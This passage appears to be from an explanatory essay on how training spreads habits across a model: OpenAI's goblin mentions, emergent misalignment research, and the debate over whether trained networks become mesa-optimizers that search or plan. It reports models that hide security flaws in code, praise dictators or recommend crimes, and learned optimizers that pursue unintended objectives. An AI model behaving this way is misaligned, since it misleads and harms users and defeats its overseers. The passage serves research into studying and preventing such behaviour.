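Because all conversations share the same weights, an update that makes a word more probable in one setting can make it more probable in others. The effect can then grow because developers often use a model's own answers as examples in *supervised fine-tuning*, a stage in which the model learns to reproduce given answers word by word. If an example mentions a goblin, training makes that mention more probable along with the rest of the answer, even if developers chose the answer for its clear explanation of a tax rule. The next model then mentions goblins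 more often, and some of its answers can become training examples too.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, as well as examples with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This investigation was more like debugging than the sycophancy episode was. OpenAI narrowed the problem down to one personality, then to one reward signal, and then found traces of it in the training data. Even so, OpenAI didn't retire Nerdy until March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign. The evidence for the spread is also indirect. The most convincing test would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI describes no such experiment.

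### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In a more worrying case of spread, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which the model answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to programming. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

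The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20 percent on eight selected questions but 6 percent on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how broad the effect was. An answer counted as misaligned only if a language model acting as judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, at least 50 for coherence. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family.

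*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two important controls in the experiment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the same effect, so extra training on code wasn't the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't have the effect either when the request gave a harmless educational reason for it, such as a class on computer security. The code was almost the same in that version, which suggests that the apparent intention behind it made the difference.

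Later work has confirmed the contrast between harmful and harmless data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly bad answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 17 to 35 percent of the time. When the same models were trained on good answers in the same fields, at most 0.42 percent of their answers were misaligned, or one in 240.

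The educational control has proved less reliable. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the educational version produced them 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, which if anything reverses the original result. However, Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step. The role of intention may depend on the model, or it may be too weak in this one to show up in its answers.

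### Why does the lesson spread?

One explanation is that pretraining on text by many kinds of authors teaches a model to represent an author's character. People who hide flaws in code probably give bad advice on other subjects too, so a model can predict text better if it uses the same representation for every topic. Fine-tuning on insecure code can then lower the loss by shifting this shared representation, often called a *persona*, which also changes the model's answers to unrelated questions.

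Vetter and colleagues tested this with a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can label. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "uncensored" assistant, and it weakened features related to refusing and to being an assistant. They then changed individual features directly. Strengthening one feature in a model trained on harmless data made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than harmful fine-tuning had produced. Weakening certain features in misaligned models cut the rate to about 1 percent. Features picked at random had almost no effect, and only a fifth of those that looked relevant could produce misalignment.

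Nadaf's evidence is similar. Before any harmful training, he located directions in the model's internal activity that separate reckless from careful speakers. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing. However, the intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it doesn't separate the spread of misalignment from the learning of that behavior.

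In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on harmful data gave more harmful answers to ordinary prompts that were closer to that data. They measured closeness for 822 prompts using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. The pattern did not appear when they instructed a model to play an evil character, and they reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. Changing the format of the data but not its content, by rewriting bad medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

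These findings count against a complete change of character, which should affect all prompts, however little they resemble the training data. They don't rule out a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens some shared features, and these affect an answer more or less depending on how closely the prompt resembles the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about the format of the data. Response length explained most of an apparent effect in which a few good examples cured a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

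Good behavior can spread as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two OpenAI models on the same data for 95 percent of the computation. For the rest, they trained one on ordinary tasks and the other on conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. The model trained on health conversations did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. The mechanism therefore isn't specific to bad behavior, and developers may be able to use it on purpose.

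Betley and colleagues knew from the start which data had caused the behavior, because they had added the data themselves and trained control models without it. Well over a year later, researchers still disagree about how the data had this effect. By contrast, a programmer who finds the faulty line behind a software bug can usually also see how it causes the problem.

### Finding and removing a habit

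Developers can use gradients to look for the training data that caused a behavior. If the gradient for a training example points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for a harmful answer, training on that example should also make the answer more probable. Reddy and colleagues tested this on the secure and insecure code from the original experiment, comparing each example's gradient with those of harmful answers unrelated to code. In a misaligned Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher for similarity than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4 percent.

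The method is fast enough for real training data. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight processors and removed the 20 percent that most resembled unsafe answers. An automated attack's success rate fell by up to 22 percent on models trained on the rest. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which a person checking for harmful content would have had no reason to delete.

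All this requires somebody to notice the behavior first. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to search real conversations for problems nobody has listed. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether the assistant was at fault. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's written rules for its models in such conversations. In one of them, it had ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, though a single offer would have been unremarkable. But the search starts from unhappy users, so it could easily miss a habit that people find charming, as some did with the goblins.

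Removing a habit can take longer than finding its cause. OpenAI deleted the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees tried the model in Codex, it still mentioned goblins. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt to suppress the mentions, which left the model's weights unchanged. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

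## Should optimization be expected to produce programs that search?

OpenAI could trace its models' mentions of goblins to answers that training had rewarded. Developers can trace less of what a searching program does, because it works out solutions as problems come up, and those solutions may resemble nothing in its training. For example, a robot that has learned fixed routes through a building can only repeat or combine them, but one that has learned to plan routes may leave through a door its developers had forgotten about. To foresee this, the developers would have to know that the robot plans and where it is trying to go.

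### From thermostats to chess programs

*Search* means generating candidate actions or solutions, evaluating them against a criterion and choosing among them. Massalin's superoptimizer is a clear example, since it tries short programs until it finds a correct one. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off without considering alternatives, so it doesn't search.

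Many systems are harder to classify. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes *selection*, which can try many options before settling on one, from *control*, which acts on the world and can't take its actions back. A guided missile may predict where its target is going without searching, if a formula turns the prediction directly into a steering command. A chess program does both, since it examines many possible moves before playing one that it can't take back. IBM's Deep Blue evaluated more than 100 million positions a second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

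Some programs search much more selectively. *A\**, a standard method for finding short paths, always continues from the position with the smallest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach it and *h* is an estimate of the number still needed. Suppose the goal is ten squares to the right on an open grid. Breadth-first search works through all 181 squares within nine steps of the start before it reaches the goal. If *h* is the distance to the goal ignoring any walls, A\* works through only the ten squares on the straight line. Search is therefore a matter of degree, and a better estimate reduces how much is needed.

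### The argument for mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained program that itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below", since this optimizer sits one level below the one that trained it. The definition concerns how a program works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in very reliably, because its designer did all the searching.

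The objective inside the program need not match the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for red things would score as well as one that looks for doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would plan efficient routes to the red objects. The bracket networks also learned unintended rules that fitted their training data, but a mesa-optimizer could pursue an unintended objective by methods that nobody had shown it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, still includes this argument, along with the point that such a program could arise in next-word prediction as well as in reinforcement learning.

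The reason to expect mesa-optimizers rests on three premises:

1. Some tasks need complex behavior, with different actions in an enormous number of situations.
2. Training favors compact programs over long ones.
3. Search is a compact way to produce complex behavior, because the program can work out each action instead of storing it.

A program that stores a path through a maze needs an instruction for every junction, which means 1,000 instructions for a path with 1,000 junctions. A routine that can search any maze takes only a few lines, however long the maze is. An optimizer that strongly favored short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

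Hubinger and colleagues add an argument from variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply *P* bits and the program will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behavior. Training can tune the behavior for each situation separately, or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that contributes *x* bits in any situation. The total for each situation is

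(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search requires 20 bits of training. Search alone then supplies 50 bits for each kind of situation, however many kinds there are. Tuning alone supplies 200 bits for each kind if there are 5 kinds, but only 10 if there are 100, so search supplies more whenever there are more than 20 kinds.

This depends heavily on the assumption that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which is rarely true of real tasks. A language model's induction component helps with many kinds of text, and a rule about protecting the king helps in most chess games. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to run the search, although Hubinger and colleagues note that the available computation limits *x*. They call the formula a toy model.

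*Risks from Learned Optimization* also describes obstacles to mesa-optimization. A program that learns a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent improves a program in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. A penalty on running time would also discourage search. The paper makes a good case that mesa-optimizers are possible and identifies conditions that would favor them. It doesn't establish that they are likely, because that depends on what kind of compactness training favors.

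### Tic-tac-toe by table and by search

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to write out both a program that searches and one that doesn't. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts 5,478 different positions that can occur in a game, including finished ones. A program can play perfectly without searching if it looks up its moves in a table that lists an optimal move for every unfinished position.

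The alternative is *minimax*, which assumes that both players will make their best moves:

```python
def value(board, player):
    if game_over(board):
        return result(board)   # 1 if X won, -1 if O won, 0 for a draw
    values = [value(place(board, cell, player), opponent(player))
              for cell in empty_cells(board)]
    return max(values) if player == "X" else min(values)
```

The function plays out every possible continuation, taking the highest value when X is to move and the lowest when O is to move. A program can then choose a move by comparing the values of the positions that the available moves lead to. From the empty board, the function makes 549,946 visits to positions, many of them repeats, and 255,168 of these visits are to finished games.

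| Program | What it stores | Positions examined for the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 5,478 positions | 1 |
| Minimax | A few lines and the rules of the game | 549,946 |
| Minimax that skips repeated positions | A few more lines, plus a record of up to 5,478 positions while it runs | 16,168 |
| Smallest table | 96 positions | 1 |

For the smallest table, Lomont treated rotated and mirrored boards as the same and chose moves that keep the number of possible later positions low. A program that uses this table never loses. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published a program that needs neither a table nor a full search. It follows an ordered list of eight rules, such as completing a row if possible and otherwise blocking the opponent's row.

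Optimizing only for short code would favor minimax over the full table. Optimizing only for less work per move would favor either table, or the rules, over minimax. Hubinger and colleagues agree that training on tic-tac-toe doesn't need to produce a mesa-optimizer, since simple rules are enough.

### What a search costs to run

Ivan Vendrov's essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that the premise about compactness confuses two kinds of simplicity. Programmers like short code because it is easier to write and check, and they often don't mind if it runs slowly. If length were all that mattered, the best sorting routine would probably be "bogosort", which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort is a search with a very simple criterion, but it would take far too long to sort a deck of cards.

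Gradient descent works under different limits, because the developer fixes the number of weights and the amount of computation before training starts. Vendrov gives the example of a network that can perform at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications in each, and has 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best answers within these limits. A program with a shorter description does not score better for that reason alone, and a program that uses computation to evaluate bad candidates has less left for better rules.

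In tic-tac-toe, this favors the table. Four bits are enough to record one of nine cells, so the table needs about 22,000 bits, or less than three kilobytes. To run minimax, the network would have to examine half a million positions in a single pass. It could do much of this in parallel, since no game lasts longer than nine moves. But the Python function is short because it calls itself, reusing the same code for each position, and an ordinary network has no such loop. The network would need separate units for different positions and could easily end up larger than the table.

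However, tic-tac-toe suits the objection unusually well. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so a chess program realistically has to use either good rules alone or good rules combined with some search. Vendrov also allows that training might favor search in some cases, such as randomly generated mazes, where there are few regularities for rules to exploit. The objection applies only to search, so a network could still pursue a goal without comparing alternatives, by correcting its course as a very elaborate thermostat does.

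Experiments with board games show that training and search can substitute for each other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studied programs for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well. If it previously had to examine 450 positions before each move, it would now need to examine about 30. Search was still valuable in Go, where the 2017 program AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than its network did alone. People wrote the search routines in both cases, so the results are little evidence of whether training would produce one.

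The objection makes search less likely than the argument from compactness suggests, at least in a network that must answer in a single run. It doesn't show that search is impossible, or even rare on tasks where good rules are hard to find.

### Search guided by learned rules

Minimax is a particularly wasteful form of search, and critics of the objection argue that a trained network would have better methods. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) replies to Vendrov's essay with two arguments, one from general-purpose heuristics (rules of thumb) and the other from the recursive structure of search.

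Ignoring a constraint is one such heuristic. The estimate in the A\* example ignores walls, and a traveler can similarly start planning a trip by ignoring the timetable. The structure of search matters because large problems break down into smaller ones, so the same procedure can be used many times. For example, a procedure that plans a whole journey can also plan how to get to the station.

These ideas help even in tic-tac-toe. If minimax skips repeated positions and treats rotated and mirrored boards as the same, it examines only 2,271 positions, fewer than the number of entries in the full table. If five cells are empty and one of them wins immediately, trying every continuation could take up to 325 positions, while a program that checks for winning moves first examines at most five.

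As the heuristics improve, though, the program looks less like a search, and with perfect heuristics it wouldn't need to search at all. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) trains a network to estimate how good each action is, partly from experience gathered by a version of A\*. After training, the program can use the network to guide a search, or it can skip the search and take the action with the best estimate.

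Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, and doesn't consider human problem-solving very search-like, since people may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. johnswentworth uses the word more broadly, for any method that accepts a wide range of objectives and finds plans that achieve them. *Searching for Search*, a later essay, concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is". A program that considers only three plans can still pick one its developers never thought of, so the number of candidates matters less for predicting surprises than which objective the program uses and whether it can solve problems unlike those in training.

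The reply shows that the amount of computation brute force requires doesn't rule out a learned search. It leaves open whether gradient descent would find such a search or find better rules first.

A mathematical result supports part of the case for planning. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve chance and that the agent can't fully observe. A planner needs such a model to predict what its candidate plans would do. But an agent can have a model without searching with it, as the guided missile shows. The theorem therefore shows that these agents have one part of a mesa-optimizer, but not that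 the other parts are possible or likely.

### What evolution shows

Biological evolution is the best-known example of an optimizer that produced programs that search. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes. It gave most of them, including plants, fixed responses, but it also produced human brains, which can imagine several courses of action and choose one. People use this ability for their own goals, and many decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues describe the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof".

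Evolution has no foresight and works by keeping small improvements, yet it produced organisms that plan and whose goals differ from what it selected for. This shows that an optimizer can produce such planners. It doesn't make the same outcome likely in machine learning, since most organisms don't plan and training differs from evolution in many ways.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that human engineers will do most of the work that evolution did. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) He prefers to compare the genome to the source code for training an AI system, a person's learning during life to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. Engineers take the place of evolution in this comparison because they write the source code.

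Byrnes also argues that automatic design suits some programs better than others. A program that recognizes trucks in photographs takes little compute to run but is very complicated, so it makes sense to let an optimizer design it. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few general principles, which people can work out. People designed every major learning algorithm he knew of. Engineers have also written search routines by hand, as in AlphaGo Zero, and developers aren't surprised when a program runs a search they wrote.

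This argument is about how people are likely to build capable systems, and developments since 2021 only partly support it. Engineers designed the transformer and the methods for training it. But nobody designed the procedures that Claude Mythos Preview uses to write exploits, which clearly came in large part from training. The argument doesn't settle whether those procedures include search.

Other critics point out that evolution and gradient descent adjust different things. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, but it has to specify a brain with something like 100 trillion connections. This bottleneck favors compact instructions that the growing brain can use many times. Gradient descent, by contrast, sets each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues noted this difference, and Vendrov considers it a reason not to expect the same result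 from current training.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay from 2025, makes a related point about loops. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses the evolution analogy to argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. A gene can produce the same protein many times, and a neuron can fire repeatedly, so a single mutation may affect a process that repeats throughout life. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once for each word or word fragment the model produces. If a search needs ten rounds of evaluation, training has to build ten versions of the evaluation in different layers. The essay retracts this argument in light of research in which transformers appeared to run an optimization procedure internally, but later reinstates it because that research used simplified networks and very particular tasks.

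The argument makes a long search within a single run less likely, but most current models don't have to answer in a single run. When a language model writes out its reasoning, it uses the same weights again for every word, and it can propose an approach, find a flaw in it and try another. The developer's limit on computation then applies to each word rather than to the whole answer. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training can produce this kind of step-by-step search, at least in a simple setting. A transformer is trained to find a goal in a branching tree. On trees only one level deep, it first learns to go down from the root and to come back up from any endpoint that isn't the goal, and it then trains on deeper trees. The easy trees reward parts of the procedure before the network has learned all of it, so gradient descent can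 arrive gradually at a program that searches.

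## Has anything like search been found inside trained networks?

A lookup table and a minimax routine can both play perfect tic-tac-toe, so good play alone doesn't show that a program searches. To show that a trained network does, researchers would have to find several candidate moves or plans represented in its internal activity, along with some evaluation of them. They would also have to show that altering the candidates or the evaluation changes the network's behavior.

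Most of the evidence comes from two techniques. In *probing*, researchers train a small classifier, usually linear, to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity, such as where a piece will go two moves later. In *intervention*, they change that activity and check whether the network's behavior changes as predicted.

Probing alone is not enough to show that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, even though the task needs no planning.

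### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a network suggests moves and a hand-written search routine explores where they lead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search routine in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer that treats the board's 64 squares like the words of a text, and it chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. Even so, its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600.

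To find positions where rules of thumb fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The network only has to output the knight move, but that move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

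Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each puzzle's position in a way that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They ran the network on the altered position and copied its activity, one square and one layer at a time, into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55.

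One attention component often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting this single connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the component's other 4,095 connections together. A probe correctly identified the third move's destination square 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

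This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in hard positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which search would require. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this with 609 puzzles, each with two about equally good continuations. Disrupting the square for the first move of one continuation made the network more likely to choose the other, and disrupting the third move's square often did too. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. But the mechanisms varied with the pattern of captures and whether checkmate was near, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

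The network's training also encouraged look-ahead more than most training does, because it rewarded the network for predicting which moves a hand-written search routine had favored.

But look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles. About 87 percent of them involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed its internal activity to counteract this bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

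The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 percent of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A short hand-written routine that compared the estimates for both moves would therefore nearly always have picked the right one. A developer who knew only that the network looks ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all these puzzles.

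### A network that plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on levels with four boxes. They gave it neither a model of the game nor a search routine, but it played as though it planned, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. The network runs its three layers three times for every move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so it has the kind of loop that an ordinary transformer lacks within a single pass.

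Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read from the network, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate as the network ran for longer without moving the player. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that didn't work, then replaced it with a longer one.

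To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short path and a long one, then changed the network's internal activity to favor the long path. Changes at the last layer worked in 98.8 percent of attempts for the player's path and 80.6 percent for a box's path. Random changes of similar size worked in only 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. They also found that the network often walks in a circle, especially at the start of a level. Its plan changes 60 percent faster while it circles than at other times, so circling seems to give it time to plan. When the researchers trained a version that could also stand still, with a slightly smaller penalty than for moving, it replaced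 some of the circling with standing still but used the same number of steps on delays. Nobody had asked for this habit, and an observer who didn't know that the network was planning would see it as a fault.

A network can follow a plan without searching, though, and Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that this network does not search. They found no internal score for each plan, and the levels where extra time helped most were not the ones where A\* has to examine the most positions.

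### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the planning to individual weights. For every square of the maze, each layer stores 32 numbers, which the researchers call channels. Many channels have a simple meaning. For example, a high value in one of them means that a box on this square will go right. Suppose a target lies below and to the right of a box, and the box can get there either by going down first or by going right first. The network then works roughly as follows:

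1. Some weights respond to the picture of the maze. They mark a few squares leading away from the box and a few leading toward the target.
2. Other weights extend each mark by a square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Weights for continuing straight are stronger than weights for turning, so a path tends to turn only where it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend paths also carry these negative values back along a blocked path and erase it, which leaves room for another.
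4. Both routes are active at first. At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, so the route with the slightly stronger marks soon wins.

The experiments support each part of this account. Erasing what the network had stored in its 59 path channels lowered its success rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. After the researchers deleted the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Editing the channels for box movements made the network take a chosen alternative action in 86.3 percent of cases. Making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. The researchers studied one network in detail and found the same mechanisms in four others trained from different random seeds.

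This network comes closest to meeting all the requirements for search. It represents competing routes at the same time, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest, and its behavior changes when researchers interfere with the routes or with the competition between them. Its evaluation is the least conventional part, because the strength of a mark serves as a rough score, which targets raise and obstacles lower. No component adds up the value of a whole plan, which may be why the earlier study didn't find one. Short routes usually win only because their two ends meet sooner.

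Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. This is reasonable if a rough score spread over many squares counts as an objective represented inside the program. If search requires scoring complete plans and picking the best, the program is a planner with some of the parts of a search. Either way, gradient descent found a working procedure for building and rejecting plans, which counts against the argument that small steps could never reach one.

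### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of whether language models prepare for later words. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares for the rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. They had expected it to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

In their main example, the researchers gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using labeled features like those in Vetter and colleagues' study, they found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had also influenced the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a word they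 chose at the line break, and the model ended the line with it 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

The two rhymes are candidates, and altering them changes the line. This is evidence of planning rather than search, because the experiments did not identify a step in which the model evaluates both rhymes and picks the better one.

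Results for other models are mixed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They could make the models switch to a different rhyme by changing the activity at the end of a couplet's first line. They also deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been leading up to it. They conclude that planning is universal in such models, even at a billion weights.

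*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a less uniform result. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts in the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, though the test used only five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 70 billion, which get the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

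This explains part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues intervened at either the line break or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. Changing the last word changes the rhyme the next line needs, so it would affect even a model that doesn't use the rhyme until the end of that line. Their test with the deleted words is better evidence that the models prepare for a rhyme.

By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model plans only if it represents a later word, such as a rhyme, in advance and that representation causes it to write something that leads up to the word. They gave Qwen models of different sizes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model can continue correctly with "an" only if it already represents "accountant". The version with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest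 versions always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them made the models better.

The same models planned much less in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen steered them toward a new rhyme, the larger ones often ended the line with it, but the words before it led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seem to write most of the line without preparing for the rhyme, then look back at the first line as they near the end.

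### Optimization on the context

A network can also optimize something without choosing among actions. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can learn to fit a small model to the examples in their context while they process it. Suppose the context gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output that goes with 3. One way to answer is to fit a line *y* = *wx* by gradient descent. Starting from *w* = 0 and using half the sum of squared errors as the loss, a single step gives

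*w* = *η* · Σ *xᵢyᵢ*

With a learning rate *η* of 0.2, *w* is 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The prediction for any new input *x* is *η* · Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢx*). A simplified attention layer can compute this sum because it multiplies the new input by each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by those products. Further layers can take more steps to improve the fit.

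This fits the "optimizer" in "mesa-optimizer" better than it fits search, because the network improves a single estimate and doesn't compare alternatives. Its objective, fitting the examples, is also what the training task rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues add that fitting a line is not agentic behavior, meaning the network isn't taking actions to reach a goal.

### Learning to search a graph

In 2024 Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers directly on a search problem, finding paths in graphs. With a carefully chosen mix of examples, the networks learned to work out, for every node at once, which other nodes it could reach. But learning became harder as the graphs grew, and neither making the networks larger nor having them write out their steps solved the problem.

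In November, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved a more encouraging result in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. Their transformers write out a depth-first search one node at a time. If A leads to B and C, C leads to D, and the target is D, the text could read A, B, A, C, D. At each step the network has to work out from the text so far which nodes it has visited.

Two layers are enough for this. The first copies information from the preceding word, as in induction, so that the entry for the end of each edge also records where the edge starts. The second uses these records to find an unvisited node that the current one leads to. A network's size (the number of attention components times their width and numerical precision) would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes *N* if it had only one layer, but size proportional to *N* log *N* is enough with two.

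Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find such a network. If the training records show the search step by step and treat all ways of labeling the nodes alike, an idealized form of gradient descent trains a two-layer transformer to carry out the search, even on graphs it has never seen. Learning may still fail under less favorable conditions, as in Saldyt and Kambhampati's experiments, where networks of a different kind learned depth-first search poorly even with a record of its steps.

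More layers allow the network to look ahead before it picks the next node. If every node has a list of the nodes within two steps of it, combining the lists of those nodes gives everything within four steps, and doing so again gives everything within eight. A transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can therefore look ahead by

1 + 2^(*k*−3)

steps. That comes to 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. However, this part of the proof covers only what deeper networks can represent. The theorem about training covers two layers, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find the longer look-ahead.

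### Search in written reasoning

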